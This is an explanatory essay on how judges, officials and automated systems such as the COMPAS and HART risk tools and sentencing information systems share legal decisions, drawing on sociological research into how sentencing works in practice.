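# Meaningful partnerships between human decision-makers and automated systems in legal decisions

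## What is a human–machine partnership in legal decisions, and when is it only nominal?

A human–machine partnership in legal decisions is an arrangement in which a person with the authority to decide a case and an automated system each contribute to the outcome. The decision-maker may be a judge, a tribunal member, a police officer or an official in a public agency. The system is any software that sorts, scores, summarises, drafts or decides cases. Its advice means any output about a case that it gives the decision-maker. Courts, police forces and agencies that adopt such software commonly keep a human as the formal decision-maker, but how much that person contributes varies a great deal.

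Suppose two benefits officials each receive a recommendation to refuse a disability claim because the claimant missed two medical appointments. One clicks "approve" within a few seconds and opens the next case. The other wonders why the claimant missed both, opens the file, finds a letter from the hospital that had admitted the claimant that week, and grants the claim. Each record shows a recommendation, an official's name and a time. If the first official works like this all day, her involvement is nominal, because she formally decides but the outcomes would almost always be the same if the recommendations took effect without her. The second official's involvement is meaningful because she can and does affect outcomes for reasons relevant to the case, though statutes define meaningful involvement more narrowly. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser draw a similar distinction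 between apparent and actual human involvement, and ask whether the appearance matters in its own right. Claimants and others affected by a decision often see only the appearance.

### Kinds of system, kinds of decision

The simplest systems apply fixed rules. A programmer writes the conditions in advance (income below a limit, form received by a date) and the software checks each case against them, so anyone who has the rules can retrace the result. For a statistical score, analysts look in past cases for characteristics associated with some outcome, such as a new arrest within two years, and give each characteristic a weight. The software adds up the weighted characteristics of a new person. A score that estimates the chance that someone will reoffend or miss court is called a risk score. In machine learning, analysts choose the data and the method, but the computer works out the pattern,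 which may involve so many conditions that nobody can follow it. Language models are trained on very large collections of text to produce more text, so their advice comes as prose, such as a summary of a file or draft reasons for a decision.

American criminal justice uses risk scores at almost every stage. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice, publishes a table of the tools that each state uses before trial, in jail and prison, on probation and on parole. Arizona's entry lists one tool for pretrial release, where use varies by locality, and others for probation statewide. Civil and administrative cases have their own software. The legal scholars Morison and Harkens (2019) begin with alternative dispute resolution, where programs help the parties reach a settlement themselves. Their British examples include online money claims and appeals against traffic penalties.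 Some systems only triage cases, sorting them into queues or levels of scrutiny before anyone decides them.

### COMPAS and HART

Writers on automation usually describe the human's role in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information and produces an outcome. A human in the loop takes part in the cycle, while a human on the loop watches it and can step in. Humans are out of the loop when nobody can affect the outcome before it takes effect. Morison and Harkens illustrate the first two terms by comparing two risk tools from criminal justice.

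The American company Northpointe, now Equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998. An assessment begins with a questionnaire. According to Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), written to answer questions from agencies considering the product, the offender may fill in the self-report section alone, or an interviewer may read out the questions word for word or gather the data through a "guided discussion" that also builds rapport. The software turns the information into scales and ranks the person on each one from 1 to 10 against a reference group of other offenders. Typically 1 to 4 counts as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

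Morison and Harkens treat COMPAS as machine learning, but its best-known scale for violence is plainer than that. In the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), Northpointe sets it out as a weighted sum of five items:

violent risk = w₁ × history of violence + w₂ × history of non-compliance + w₃ × vocational and educational problems − w₄ × current age − w₅ × age at first arrest

Each w is a weight that reflects how strongly the item was associated with later offences against the person in Northpointe's data. Severson (2026) points out in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* that the company has kept the weights secret. In an example Northpointe invented, a 51-year-old man has three arrests for assault or domestic violence, one for a violent property offence and one for a weapons offence, yet he scores only 3, largely because of his age and because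 he was first arrested at 33. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8. The sum excludes his current offence. Northpointe expected staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances "which the computer is not sensitive to". It told agencies to encourage staff to override the computed risk in those cases and record a reason that supervisors could monitor.

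People collect the information for a COMPAS assessment and review its result. Morison and Harkens use the assessment as their example of a human in the loop.

Morison and Harkens's example of a human on the loop is HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool. Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, developed it with statisticians at the University of Cambridge to help custody officers decide what to do with people under arrest. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) explains that the model draws on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012 and uses 34 predictors, most of them about the suspect's past offending. It consists of 509 decision trees, which together contain over 4.2 million decision points. Each tree applies a branching series of tests to the predictors and ends in a forecast of high, moderate or low risk, and the most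 common forecast becomes the result. A moderate forecast made the suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that replaced prosecution for those who completed it. The data came from the force's own computers, so on Morison and Harkens's account the officer became involved only after the forecast had been made.

However, Durham required its officers to record their own forecast whenever they used the first version of HART. Oswald and colleagues report that officer and model agreed only 55.5% of the time, and that officers avoided the extremes, with 61.4% of their forecasts being for moderate risk. The officers had formed their own views, but these figures don't show how they used them when deciding cases.

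COMPAS is still in use. Staff in Wisconsin completed 29,181 assessments in the year to June 2025, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025), and the results guide supervision levels, programme places and responses to violations. In an earlier training presentation, *COMPAS*, the department said the tool is not a "replacement for professional discretion". In New Mexico, the Bernalillo County jail uses COMPAS to assign security levels to people still in custody when staff classify them, within 72 hours of admission. Severson's draft evaluation for the jail puts the override rate at about 4.8% between 2021 and 2024, and some of those overrides were required by jail policy rather than based on an officer's judgment.

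Durham police stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep the model up to date and within legal and ethical oversight, according to Thompson (2022) in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* gives 2021 as the end date and says that the force had by then assessed 12,200 people a total of 22,265 times. In the pilot study that Thompson describes, HART's forecasts were right 53.8% of the time, barely more often than the officers' forecasts, which were right 52.2% of the time. The officers' accuracy is a better benchmark for HART than the coin flip to which Fair Trials compares it, because HART's forecasts had three possible answers.

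### Why a human at the end may not help

Morison and Harkens start from the claim that judging is a social activity. They do not deny that computers calculate well, but they argue that law deals with conflicts between people, including conflicts over the correct or appropriate use of the computer, and that no calculation can settle a dispute about its own authority. They support this with socio-legal research on how judges and officials actually reach decisions. They therefore doubt that software will ever fully reproduce what a judge does in a courtroom. They note that even an official advisory group keen on online courts in England and Wales foresaw "intelligent assistants" for judges and never proposed replacing judges.

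Morison and Harkens argue against treating semi-automated justice, in which a system advises and a human decides, as a safe alternative to full replacement. In their view, the system's advice brings an algorithmic frame of reference into the process, which alters what an appropriate decision looks like. Solove and Matsumi (2024) make a related argument about evidence. They argue that automated decisions rely on what can be counted and leave out what cannot, which changes the nature of the decision itself. If a human becomes involved only after that change, their approval may leave the problems of automation in place.

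COMPAS is a fairly concrete example of how this could work. Jail officers in Bernalillo County still have discretion, meaning they can choose between lawful outcomes. But they can follow the recommended security level without explanation, while departing from it requires one of 14 reasons the jail has approved.

Morison and Harkens's doubt about full replacement is most convincing for contested trials and less so for a traffic penalty, where there may be little to interpret. They also wrote in 2019, before language models could draft a plausible judgment. Their claim about semi-automation would hold even if machines could judge tolerably well, because it concerns how advice affects people, but they base it on social theory rather than measurement. Durham's officers disagreed with HART almost half the time, but this does not refute the claim, because officers and model were both forecasting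 re-arrest in the same three bands. An officer who thought the forecast was irrelevant could not express that by choosing a band.

### Gates and switches

The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe a person's position relative to a loop, which is hard to specify exactly. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead ask whether a decision would still be made if the human did nothing. If it could not be made, the human's involvement is constitutive, which they compare to a gate. If it would be made by default but the human could have stopped or changed it, the involvement is corrective, like a switch. For example, an official's involvement is constitutive if an agency sends no refusal letter until the official approves it, and corrective if the letters go out at midnight unless the official intervenes.

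Baum and Laux's definition of a gate can overturn the older labels. Morison and Harkens place HART's custody officer on the loop because he came in late. But HART's 509 trees could not charge suspects or send them to Checkpoint, and nothing happened to a suspect until an officer decided. The officer's decision is therefore a gate under Baum and Laux's definition, however late it comes.

Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as constitutive even where the human rubber-stamps every case, but they say that signing off in this way is not oversight. Someone with an effective veto over an automatic process, and the training and time to use it, may protect people better. The distinction describes how the work fits together, and it is useful because it keeps anyone from citing a required signature as proof of judgment. It also shows why timing matters. An auditor who reads last week's decisions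 can improve next week's, but she can't help the people last week's decisions affected unless the agency holds its decisions back until she has read them.

Baum and Laux also distinguish partnerships by how far the human's thinking depends on the system. In complementary intelligence, the system only adds information, and the human could have formed the same judgment independently. In hybrid intelligence, the human's judgment could not have had the same content without the system. They classify a judge's use of a risk score as complementary because she weighs the score alongside her own legal reasoning and her impressions of the case. Morison and Harkens give a reason to doubt that this classification is stable. A judge who has read risk scores for ten years may have come to see defendants as bundles of risk factors, even when she rejects the score. Baum and Laux accept that such drift can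 happen, and warn that it erodes the independence a judge needs to check the system.

### A working test

Constitutive involvement means that there would be no outcome without the human. It does not establish whether the human would have changed the outcome, which is where the two benefits officials differ. A particular case can be tested by asking whether the human could have changed the outcome for a reason that bears on the case, and whether they would have.

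"Could" covers authority, time and access to the file. "Would" concerns what the decision-maker was disposed to do if the reason had been there, so agreeing with the system is not in itself a failing. If the second official had opened the file and found no hospital letter, she would have refused the claim just as her colleague did, and her involvement would have been no less real. The clause about reasons excludes an official who overrides the system at random, or because he dislikes the claimant's surname. He changes outcomes but contributes nothing that anyone should want from a human decision-maker.

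The test is awkward to apply because half of it concerns something that did not happen, so a single file will rarely show whether an officer passes, but it does help an observer decide where to look. HART used only Durham's own records and had no access to the national police databases, so Oswald and colleagues expected that custody officers would often know things that overrode its forecast. An officer might see a "moderate" forecast for a suspect with a string of serious offences in another part of the country. The custody record would carry the officer's name whether or not he passed the test. He passes if he had time during his shift to search the national records and would have acted on what he found, and this holds even on nights when the search turns up nothing. He fails if he would have sent the suspect to Checkpoint without looking, or if he had looked but thought it easier to go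 along with the computer.

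## How do judges and officials reach decisions in practice?

Researchers disagree about how judges and officials reach decisions, which partly determines whether they would change an outcome for a reason that bears on the case. On the legal-analytical view, one person applies rules to separate factors at one moment. On the social-process view, many people make a legal decision over time, by interpreting cases and accounting for them to others. Much of the argument concerns criminal sentencing, where judges usually have wide discretion.

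### One judge, separate factors

On the legal-analytical view, a judge sentencing a burglar starts with the offence and finds the usual range of sentences for it. She moves up the range for aggravating factors, such as a frightened victim, and down it for mitigating factors, such as an apology. Then she adjusts for the burglar's record and character. American sentencing guidelines turn this into a grid, with the severity of the crime along one axis and the criminal record along the other. The COMPAS violence scale, which is a weighted sum, has a similar form.

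Some courts reject an arithmetical approach to sentencing. In the Australian case of Markarian v The Queen (2005), Justice McHugh described sentencing as an "instinctive synthesis", in which the judge identifies all the relevant factors, discusses their significance and only then makes a value judgment about the sentence. His account still has a single judge considering the factors alone. Roach Anleu, Brewer and Mack (2017), in *Locating the Judge within Sentencing Research*, argue that legal scholars usually treat the judge as a conduit through which the law passes. They find a similar abstraction in the work of statistical researchers, who correlate sentences with factors such as offence, race and age and then infer what judges must have been thinking. Albonetti, for instance, explained a link between race and punishment by what judges believe about the causes of crime, but had no data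 from judges themselves.

### Cases as stories

Cyrus Tata, a law professor at the University of Strathclyde, argues in *Conceptions and Representations of the Sentencing Decision Process* (1997) that the idea of a sentencing factor is problematic because the same fact can make a sentence harsher or more lenient. A judge may be reluctant to imprison one offender because he would lose his job, but sympathise with another because he is unemployed. Drunkenness can suggest that someone acted out of character or that he was reckless. Shapland, whose research Tata cites, counted 229 mitigating factors, some of which were aggravating in other cases.

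Tata's deeper objection is that judges don't start with separate facts, so a better statistical model, in which the effect of drunkenness depends on the other facts, wouldn't solve the problem. He describes a man convicted by a Scottish court of sodomy against two boys and rape of a girl. Researchers who record one "principal offence" per case have to pick one of the three convictions, while the judge sees a father who has systematically abused his children for years. Similarly, eight thefts of cheap items from eight shops in one day look to a judge like professional shoplifting, and three driving convictions together look like joyriding.

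Tata calls these "typical whole case stories". In his fullest example, which he invented, a young man has recently split up with his girlfriend and rarely sees their baby daughter. He becomes dependent on a drug, robs chemists to get it, sells some to people his own age and takes the rest. On the legal-analytical view, the robbery belongs under "offence" and the break-up and addiction under "offender". Tata thinks each explains the other. The judge understands from the addiction why he robbed a chemist rather than a bank, and from the robbery how bad the addiction had become.

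Judges often say that every case is unique. Tata repeats Hood's reply that judges also rely on their experience, which would be useless if cases had nothing in common. Tata himself suggests that a judge recognises the type of story early, has a provisional sentence in mind, and then checks whether the details confirm or count against it.

In the 1997 article, Tata mainly reinterprets other people's research and does not explain how to test his alternative. He emphasizes that lists of factors predict sentences badly. This could be because judges respond to whole stories, but it could also be because they are simply inconsistent.

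### Interpretation, process and performance

Tata (2020) argues in *Sentencing Decision-Making* that sentencing is a social process because people interpret cases, do so collaboratively over time, and perform roles and ideals as they go. His earlier fieldwork in Scotland has examples of all three.

*Humanising Punishment?* (Tata, 2019) gives a good example of interpretation. It draws on a four-year study of pre-sentence reports, which social workers often write to tell the court about an offender's background and attitude to the offence. A researcher observed the interviews and wrote a "shadow" report from the same information, so the team could ask the real report writer why she had put things differently. The team then examined how judges read the reports. The main participants were 22 report writers, 26 judges and 11 defence lawyers.

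An offender whom Tata calls Patrick Swan pleaded guilty to carrying a lock-back knife, but told the report writer that he had been carrying a screwdriver, which she understood he used for stealing. Scots law can treat either object as an offensive weapon, so she wrote that he'd had "an offensive weapon", had used it to get into locked areas and had not meant to hurt anyone. This wording avoided contradicting his plea, and she hoped to keep him out of prison. But a judge who discussed the case in a focus group saw the weapon as a sign of violence that set Swan apart from the usual drug addict who steals.

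Other people had also shaped the case before any judge saw it. Police officers write their reports around the ingredients needed to prove an offence. Scottish prosecutors draft charges in standard wording, which they call a "style". Defence lawyers advise on the plea, and report writers add the background. Most sentencing in the English-speaking world follows a guilty plea rather than a trial, so the judge depends heavily on the file these people put together. Although she can reject their suggestions, she can't easily recover information they left out.

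One example of performed emotion comes from a defence solicitor, who told Tata's team about a sheriff (a judge in Scotland's intermediate courts) who had to take over a colleague's cases at short notice. Faced with a batch of reports to read, the sheriff phoned the clerk to say he was in a foul mood and would send everyone to jail. The solicitor thought the sheriff hoped half the defendants would run away. Court regulars knew he was joking, but the defendants might not. This is one solicitor's story about someone else's motives, but it describes a judge displaying an emotion for a practical purpose, which is hard to fit into a theory where emotion only interferes with reasoning.

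### Sentencing as craftwork

In *Sentencing as Craftwork and the Binary Epistemologies of the Discretionary Decision Process* (2007), Tata compares sentencing to a craft, an idea he takes from Kritzer, who had applied the sociologist Howard Becker's work on craft to judging. A carpenter makes useful things to a consistent standard for customers, deals with unexpected problems, and has skills she can't fully put into words. Judges also struggle to explain their skill, and tend to talk about instinct, experience or a feel for the case when researchers ask how they chose a sentence. Tata thinks these answers, which legal scholars have often complained about, are what one would expect from people who have done similar work so many times that the right sentence seems obvious.

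Tata distinguishes two audiences for a criminal sentence. Outsiders include the defendant, the victim and the press. Insiders are the lawyers, clerks and other professionals who know how the court usually works. A judge's reasons often look bland or contradictory on paper, perhaps because they have to satisfy people who want different things. Tata says that reasons need to be justifiable rather than true, although he doesn't accuse judges of lying.

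He then argues that looking for the "real" reasoning behind a judge's account is futile, because nobody can observe thought separately from its expression. This seems too strong. Even without observing judges' thoughts, a researcher can give two groups of judges case files that differ in one detail and compare the sentences they impose. If the sentences differ, the detail affected them, even if the judges say it didn't.

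### Rules and discretion

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, an empty space surrounded by rules. On this view, adding rules leaves less room for discretion. Tata replies that applying rules involves a great deal of discretion, and that rules also heavily shape the decisions left to discretion.

Tata gives examples of judges following rules where the law leaves them discretion. For 13 years, one sheriff had sent even first offenders to prison for a particular offence. No statute required this, and the sheriff called it "public policy". Lawyers who knew the court could predict the sentence as reliably as if Parliament had fixed it. To show that judges also have discretion where the law seems to bind them, Tata cites Cover's history of American judges under the Fugitive Slave Act. These judges lamented the harsh results and claimed to be helpless, but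 they had lawful ways to soften them, so deciding that they had no choice was itself an exercise of discretion. Another sheriff thought prison was the best drug detox available locally. Despite appeal court guidance against doing so, he calculated how long an offender would actually serve, to make sure the offender could finish the treatment.

Tata concludes that it is implausible that more rules mean less discretion. His examples support the more modest claim that decision-makers help set the limits of their own discretion, and that work habits can bind them as tightly as law. But a rule can still make one option much harder to choose than another, as the Bernalillo County jail's list of approved reasons for departing from COMPAS does. Two officers with the same formal discretion may use it very differently, but the list discourages both from departing.

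### The queue behind the case

Many of these habits come from having too much to do. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, teachers and welfare workers make policy through the ways they cope with their workload. They have more clients than they can properly attend to, so they develop routines and sort people into simplified types. Even when a statute entitles every claimant to individual consideration, claimants get only as much as the official's routine allows.

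The other cases in an official's workload also affect how serious a case seems. Tata takes from Robert Emerson the idea that officials judge cases as part of a stream. For example, a punch in a pub may seem trivial to a prosecutor who has spent the morning on stabbings and serious to one whose other files are parking offences, even if both have read the file correctly. An experiment that presents the punch by itself would miss this effect.

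Keith Hawkins offered a way to combine these influences in *Law as Last Resort* (2002), a study of how British health and safety inspectors decide whether to prosecute. He distinguished the surround, the field and the frame of a decision. The surround is the wider political and economic setting. The field is the legal and organisational setting in which the official works, including its aims and resources. The frame is how the official makes sense of the particular case.

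In the case of the disability claimant who missed two medical appointments because she was in hospital, a newspaper campaign about benefit fraud would belong to the surround, and a target of 40 decisions a day to the field. The official's frame might be "someone who doesn't bother to turn up" or "someone who may be ill". The campaign and the target make the first frame easier to adopt and the second harder to check, but they don't determine which one he chooses.

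### What the personal story does for the professionals

Tata, in *'Ritual individualisation'* (2019), argues that considering a defendant's life before sentencing helps professionals get through their cases, though reformers usually assume that it slows the system down and makes it kinder. Professionals need to see themselves as people who presume innocence, let defendants take part freely and attend to each individual, yet their daily work consists largely of processing guilty pleas at speed. Ritual individualisation, the work on a person's story before sentencing, lets them keep this view of themselves while still processing pleas quickly.

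According to Tata, this work changes how the person appears to the court in four ways. Her own voice and story emerge, so she appears to be taking part freely. Her social disadvantages tend to seem less relevant. An ambiguous admission becomes a full and sincere confession. She appears as a culpable offender who is ready for punishment.

*Humanising Punishment?* describes an attempt at the third of these changes in the case of a woman called Carrie Villiers. Villiers had pleaded guilty to assaulting a police officer, including biting him. When Jodie, the social worker writing her report, interviewed her, Villiers complained that the police had handled her roughly. She couldn't remember everything, but she looked shocked at the description of the bite and said she "didn't do that". She had pleaded guilty to get it out of the way. Jodie told her she shouldn't have pleaded guilty to something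 she hadn't done, and advised her to speak to her lawyer.

Jodie's report stated that Villiers had pleaded guilty to the assault but had "no recollection" of it. If the report had recorded a denial, the judge would have had to ask whether the plea was sound, and perhaps reopen the case, but a failure of memory is compatible with guilt. Jodie hinted at the problem by mentioning the head injury Villiers suffered during her arrest, and hoped the defence lawyer would "dig this out". She saw this as supporting her client.

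Tata calls this "case-cleansing", but he doesn't regard it as a sham, because reports can lead to lighter sentences and the judges and lawyers in his study cared whether defendants thought the process was fair. The report also benefits the professionals by removing a doubt that would be awkward for everyone in the room and by saving time. One defence lawyer said that judges sometimes tell him he needn't address them unless he disagrees with the report's recommendation. Villiers is heard to some extent, but the judge gets only a hint of her most important objection.

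These cases show how the process can work, but they don't establish how often it works that way. Tata didn't compare the speed of cases with and without reports, so the claim that reports save time depends mainly on what practitioners told his team. There is stronger evidence for the alterations in the two reports, because researchers were present when Swan and Villiers gave their own accounts.

### Judges who use very little

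Behavioural researchers think that judges who say they weigh many factors may use only a few. Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton studied English magistrates' bail decisions, which determine whether a defendant stays free before trial. They found that a simple rule of thumb described these decisions better than rules that weigh all the factors.

Barton Beebe's *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement* (2006) found something similar in written judgments. American courts use long lists of factors to decide whether consumers are likely to confuse two trademarks, including how similar the marks are and how closely the goods compete. Beebe reported that a few factors were decisive and that judges' findings on the others tended to follow the result. A judgment might discuss every factor even though two or three had settled the case.

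Tata cites older research with similar findings. Van Duyne found that prosecutors picked out the information that fitted a single dimension, such as "professional" or "social misfit", and largely ignored the rest. When Crombag and colleagues asked experienced lawyers to think aloud while solving civil cases, the lawyers often reached a provisional answer early and then searched for arguments to support it. Elstein and colleagues found that doctors, too, made diagnoses in a simpler way than they imagined.

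Both accounts therefore imply that stated reasons are a poor guide to how someone reached a decision. They may even describe the same event. A judge who sees eight thefts in one day may immediately think "professional shoplifter". To her, this is a whole story, but a statistician may see her decision as following a rule with one factor, the number of thefts.

The two accounts conflict over whether the rest of the file matters. Suppose the eight thefts stay the same, but in one version the thief is stealing baby food for her child. This should change the sentence if whole stories guide judges, because it changes what kind of case it is, but not if judges stop after counting the thefts. A researcher could test this, and the answer probably varies with the judge, the type of case and how many cases are waiting.

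The behavioural evidence also has gaps. A rule can fit someone's decisions without being the rule they used, particularly when factors tend to occur together. Roach Anleu and colleagues question how far findings from hypothetical cases apply to real courtrooms, where other people are present. Even a rule that predicts every decision would not explain why the police recorded one fact and left out another, or why a court spends time on a personal story that barely affects the sentence.

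The social-process view can explain those things, but it is much worse at predicting the outcome of the next case. Its interview evidence is also open to doubt, because if judges shape their accounts to suit an audience, they may do the same for a researcher. Tata's strongest material is therefore the comparison between what defendants told report writers and what appeared in the reports, which doesn't depend on anyone's description of their own thinking.

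### Does "social process" excuse bias?

The idea that sentencing is a craft may not reassure someone who received a longer sentence because of her race. Bushway and Piehl, whose research Roach Anleu and colleagues cite, found that African Americans in Maryland received sentences 20% longer on average than white people of the same age and gender for whom the guidelines recommended the same sentence. A defender of judges could point to details of each case that the guidelines miss, but stereotypes can also shape how judges interpret a case. For example, a judge may more readily see one defendant than another as a "professional criminal".

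Tata argues that inconsistency between judges is undesirable because it undermines equality before the law and makes it harder for defendants to decide whether and when to plead guilty. But he also argues that it persists partly because it is useful. Defence lawyers with too many cases sometimes count on clients failing to turn up after hearing which judge is sitting. Lawyers can also use a judge's harsh reputation to persuade clients that a guilty plea has earned them an unusually good deal. If this is right, telling judges what their colleagues do will not remove the inconsistency, because ignorance is not the main cause.

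The social-process view also covers people other than the judge. Differences in police contact, arrests and plea bargaining can build up before sentencing, so a reform aimed only at judges may leave much of the inequality in place. Spreading the decision among many people is also morally dangerous. In *Humanising Punishment?*, Tata uses Bauman's work on indifference to suffering to argue that responsibility can end up belonging to "no one in particular". His remedy is for the judge to deal with the defendant face to face.

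This answers the charge that Tata is making excuses, but others could still use his ideas that way. He suggests that some apparent disparity comes from the fixed categories researchers use. That may be true, but anyone could say it about any unwelcome statistic. A judge who claims that two cases were different should be able to describe the difference in terms that would also apply if the defendants' races were swapped. Nobody could have discovered the 20% gap in Maryland by watching a single hearing. Tata accepts that quantitative research has a place, and proposes that it compare whole case stories rather than isolated factors. Researchers would still have to check that their descriptions of the stories didn't reflect the bias they were trying to measure.

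### When a machine joins the process

Any account of how humans and machines could decide cases together has to accommodate five features of the work.

Many people contribute to a decision, so a system may affect it even if the judge never uses the software. If a language model drafts pre-sentence reports, for instance, it takes over part of Jodie's job. Asking only whether the judge can overrule the model would miss most of that change. It also matters whether anyone still hears Carrie Villiers say that she didn't bite the officer, and what happens to her statement afterwards.

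The facts are also constructed. A database would record that Villiers assaulted a police officer and that Swan carried a knife. Software trained on such records absorbs the compromises behind them, including guilty pleas that people entered to get a case over with. A person who checks the software's output against the same records will find that they match. To check it better, she would need a source outside those records, such as the defendant.

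Judges interpret the facts of a case together, so a risk score probably affects how they read the other facts. If a young man is rated "high risk", a judge may see his missed appointment as defiance rather than forgetfulness. A fixed sum, like the COMPAS violence scale, gives each item a fixed weight regardless of the other facts. More complex models can let the meaning of one fact depend on others, but only if someone has recorded those others in a form the model can use.

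Judges and officials write reasons for an audience, and this matters more now that language models can write them too. A model could produce reasons that satisfy an appeal court even though nobody had reached the decision on that basis. Judges' own reasons may also be a poor record of their thinking, as the trademark cases Beebe studied suggest, but a judge who signs her reasons can at least be made to answer questions about them. Her explanation for rejecting a risk score deserves the same caution as her explanation for a sentence, because it may be honest and still tell an outsider little about how the score affected her view of the case.

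Finally, organisations that adopt these systems already have too many cases, so officials will tend to use a system in whatever way clears the queue, even if its designers meant it to prompt closer thought. Suppose a summary saves a benefits official ten minutes per file. She could spend that time looking for the hospital letter, but if her manager raises the daily target from 40 decisions to 60, she will probably have less time to look for it than before.

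## What happened when judges were given systems to inform their sentencing?

From the 1980s, courts in several countries tried sentencing information systems, which show a judge the range of sentences that courts have passed in similar cases but do not recommend a sentence. This software left judges' discretion formally untouched. In 1953 Morris had already proposed giving judges information about past sentences so they could see "where they stand in relation to their brethren", according to Gormley, O'Malley and colleagues (2022) in *Assessing Methodological Approaches to Sentencing Data & Analysis*, a review for the Irish judiciary.

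These systems are a fairly easy test of the idea of partnership, because senior judges wanted and helped design some of them, and no judge had to follow or even open one.

### Looking up a case

Suppose a judge in Scotland's High Court, which tries the most serious crimes, is considering a six-year sentence for a robbery. She enters a few features of the case, such as the type of offence and the offender's record. The software finds past cases that share those features and shows how many ended in each type and length of sentence. She can change a feature to see whether the pattern changes. In the Scottish system, she could also read earlier judges' notes on anything important that the categories missed.

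If most similar robberies led to sentences of four to seven years, a six-year sentence is within the usual range. The display doesn't show whether this robbery is worse than most, so the judge has to work that out herself. Tata, Wilson and Hutton (1996), who helped to build the Scottish system, point out in *Representations of Knowledge and Discretionary Decision-Making by Decision-Support Systems* that she can go outside the range, though she would probably want a good reason.

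Some other programs of the period went further. American federal courts had ASSYST, which worked out what the national sentencing guidelines implied for a case. Bainbridge's program for magistrates in England and Wales checked whether a proposed sentence was lawful before showing them the pattern of past penalties.

The more exactly a judge describes her case, the fewer cases she can compare it with. If each feature she entered halved the number of matches in a database of 6,000 cases, five features would leave about 190 and ten would leave about six, which is too few to show a range of sentences. Schild criticised an early Canadian system for running out of cases quickly because it had no hierarchy of variables to determine which feature to drop first.

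### Which cases are similar?

Designers usually built the search screen around the legal name of the offence and let the judge add aggravating and mitigating factors, which reflects the legal-analytical view. Tata and colleagues thought this design suited the people who secure convictions better than those who pass sentences, because a label such as "robbery" covers conduct that varies widely in seriousness.

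When a case involves several convictions, an administrative body, often outside the court, typically records the whole sentence against one "principal" conviction, as Gormley and colleagues explain. Suppose a court gives a man four years for assault, followed by three for theft. If the record shows seven years for assault, anyone who later searches the records for assault sentences will think courts punish assault more severely than they do.

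The Scottish team gave judges two ways to search. The first began with the principal conviction and added the other details. The second treated several convictions as a single course of conduct, so a judge sentencing the father who had abused his three children could look for cases of prolonged abuse. This put into practice Tata's view that judges understand cases as whole stories.

Hutton, Tata and their colleagues couldn't build this from official records, which lacked much of what judges wanted to know. They went through the court's own papers and devised new categories, which they tested on judges and revised. Judges made the important decisions about what counted as similar. Later, the judges' clerks were supposed to fill in a template for each new case.

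Judges were more likely to find their own categories useful, but building the database on them limited what it could show. If judges were wrong to treat two kinds of case as different, the database would separate those cases and hide the inconsistency. The range of past sentences also could not show whether the whole range was too harsh.

### Canada and New South Wales

John Hogarth's system ran in British Columbia from 1987 to 1992. The IT director told Tata and colleagues privately that the project had consulted judges too little, especially in its early stages, and that judges didn't find the information helpful. The system was also very expensive, particularly the data collection and the powerful mainframe.

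Anthony Doob and his colleague Park's system ran for six years in four provinces. By 1990 only Saskatchewan's version was still running, and towards the end it contained information only from the province's Court of Appeal. Saskatchewan, whose Court of Appeal had backed the system, was also the only province with reports of reasonable use. Courts eventually abandoned both Doob's system and Hogarth's.

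The system in New South Wales has lasted much longer. Development began in 1988 under the state's Judicial Commission, chaired by the Chief Justice. The Commission also trains judges and monitors their conduct. The system combined penalty statistics with sentencing law and summaries of appeal judgments, and by 2000 it covered about 170,000 local-court cases from a two-year period. If each feature halved the number of matching cases, as in the earlier example, a judge could enter ten features and still have about 166 cases to look at.

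In *Book Review*, Hall (2020) reviews Tata's book on sentencing and mentions in passing that the New South Wales system is "widely used", but gives no figures. She thinks judges there keep considerable discretion, although they also work with mandatory sentences and with guideline judgments, in which an appeal court explains how to sentence a type of offence. The Judicial Commission itself had earlier reported growing use, based on log-in counts. In 1996, Tata and colleagues noted that nobody had evaluated the system systematically.

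The Netherlands also had a prototype. Ireland had a working system, inspired by Scotland's, and its developers decided early on to make the data public. The system later stopped running, reportedly for lack of money.

### How the Scottish system withered

The Scottish project began when the Lord Justice-Clerk, Scotland's second most senior judge, saw a demonstration of the New South Wales system at a conference and approached the law school at the University of Strathclyde. At the time, government ministers were proposing more intrusive ways to control sentencing, and senior judges saw a voluntary database as an alternative.

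A feasibility study ran from June 1993 to January 1995. The team then built a database of over 6,000 cases, and 18 High Court judges piloted it for up to 18 months. The database eventually held about 15,000 cases, covering every sentence the High Court had passed over 15 years and changes made on appeal.

Tata and colleagues had already warned in 1996 that Scotland had no long-term plan for a permanent body to run its system and defend its budget, like the one in New South Wales. Without one, it might be hard to find money for improvements that judges asked for.

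Gormley and colleagues report that the database went out of date after the university handed it to the court service. The threat of political interference seemed to have passed, and the new head of the criminal appeal court did not champion the database. The court service declined to introduce the training and quality checks the researchers had recommended, and clerks saw no need to enter new cases. Judges then consulted the database less, which must have given the clerks even less reason to update it. Senior judges had not allowed the public to use it, on the grounds that it was still a pilot, so nobody outside the judiciary could complain about the missing cases.

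Tata helped to build the system and co-wrote this account of its decline, so it is partly a developer's explanation of why the intended users lost interest. The judge who declined to champion the database might have had doubts about its accuracy or usefulness that the account doesn't record. But the researchers' 1996 warning makes their explanation more credible, because they identified the weakness before the system failed.

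Scotland has not replaced the database. Its Sentencing Council, established in 2015, has a legal duty to promote consistency. When the council commissioned a study of possible unfairness between social groups, Tata, Gormley and colleagues (2026) asked for detailed official data so they could compare similar cases. They report in *Exploring Unwarranted Disparities in Sentencing in Scotland* that this proved impossible. Earlier Scottish studies had not accounted even for the seriousness of the offence or an early guilty plea. They discuss the old High Court system as one model for collecting better data, alongside smaller surveys on particular questions.

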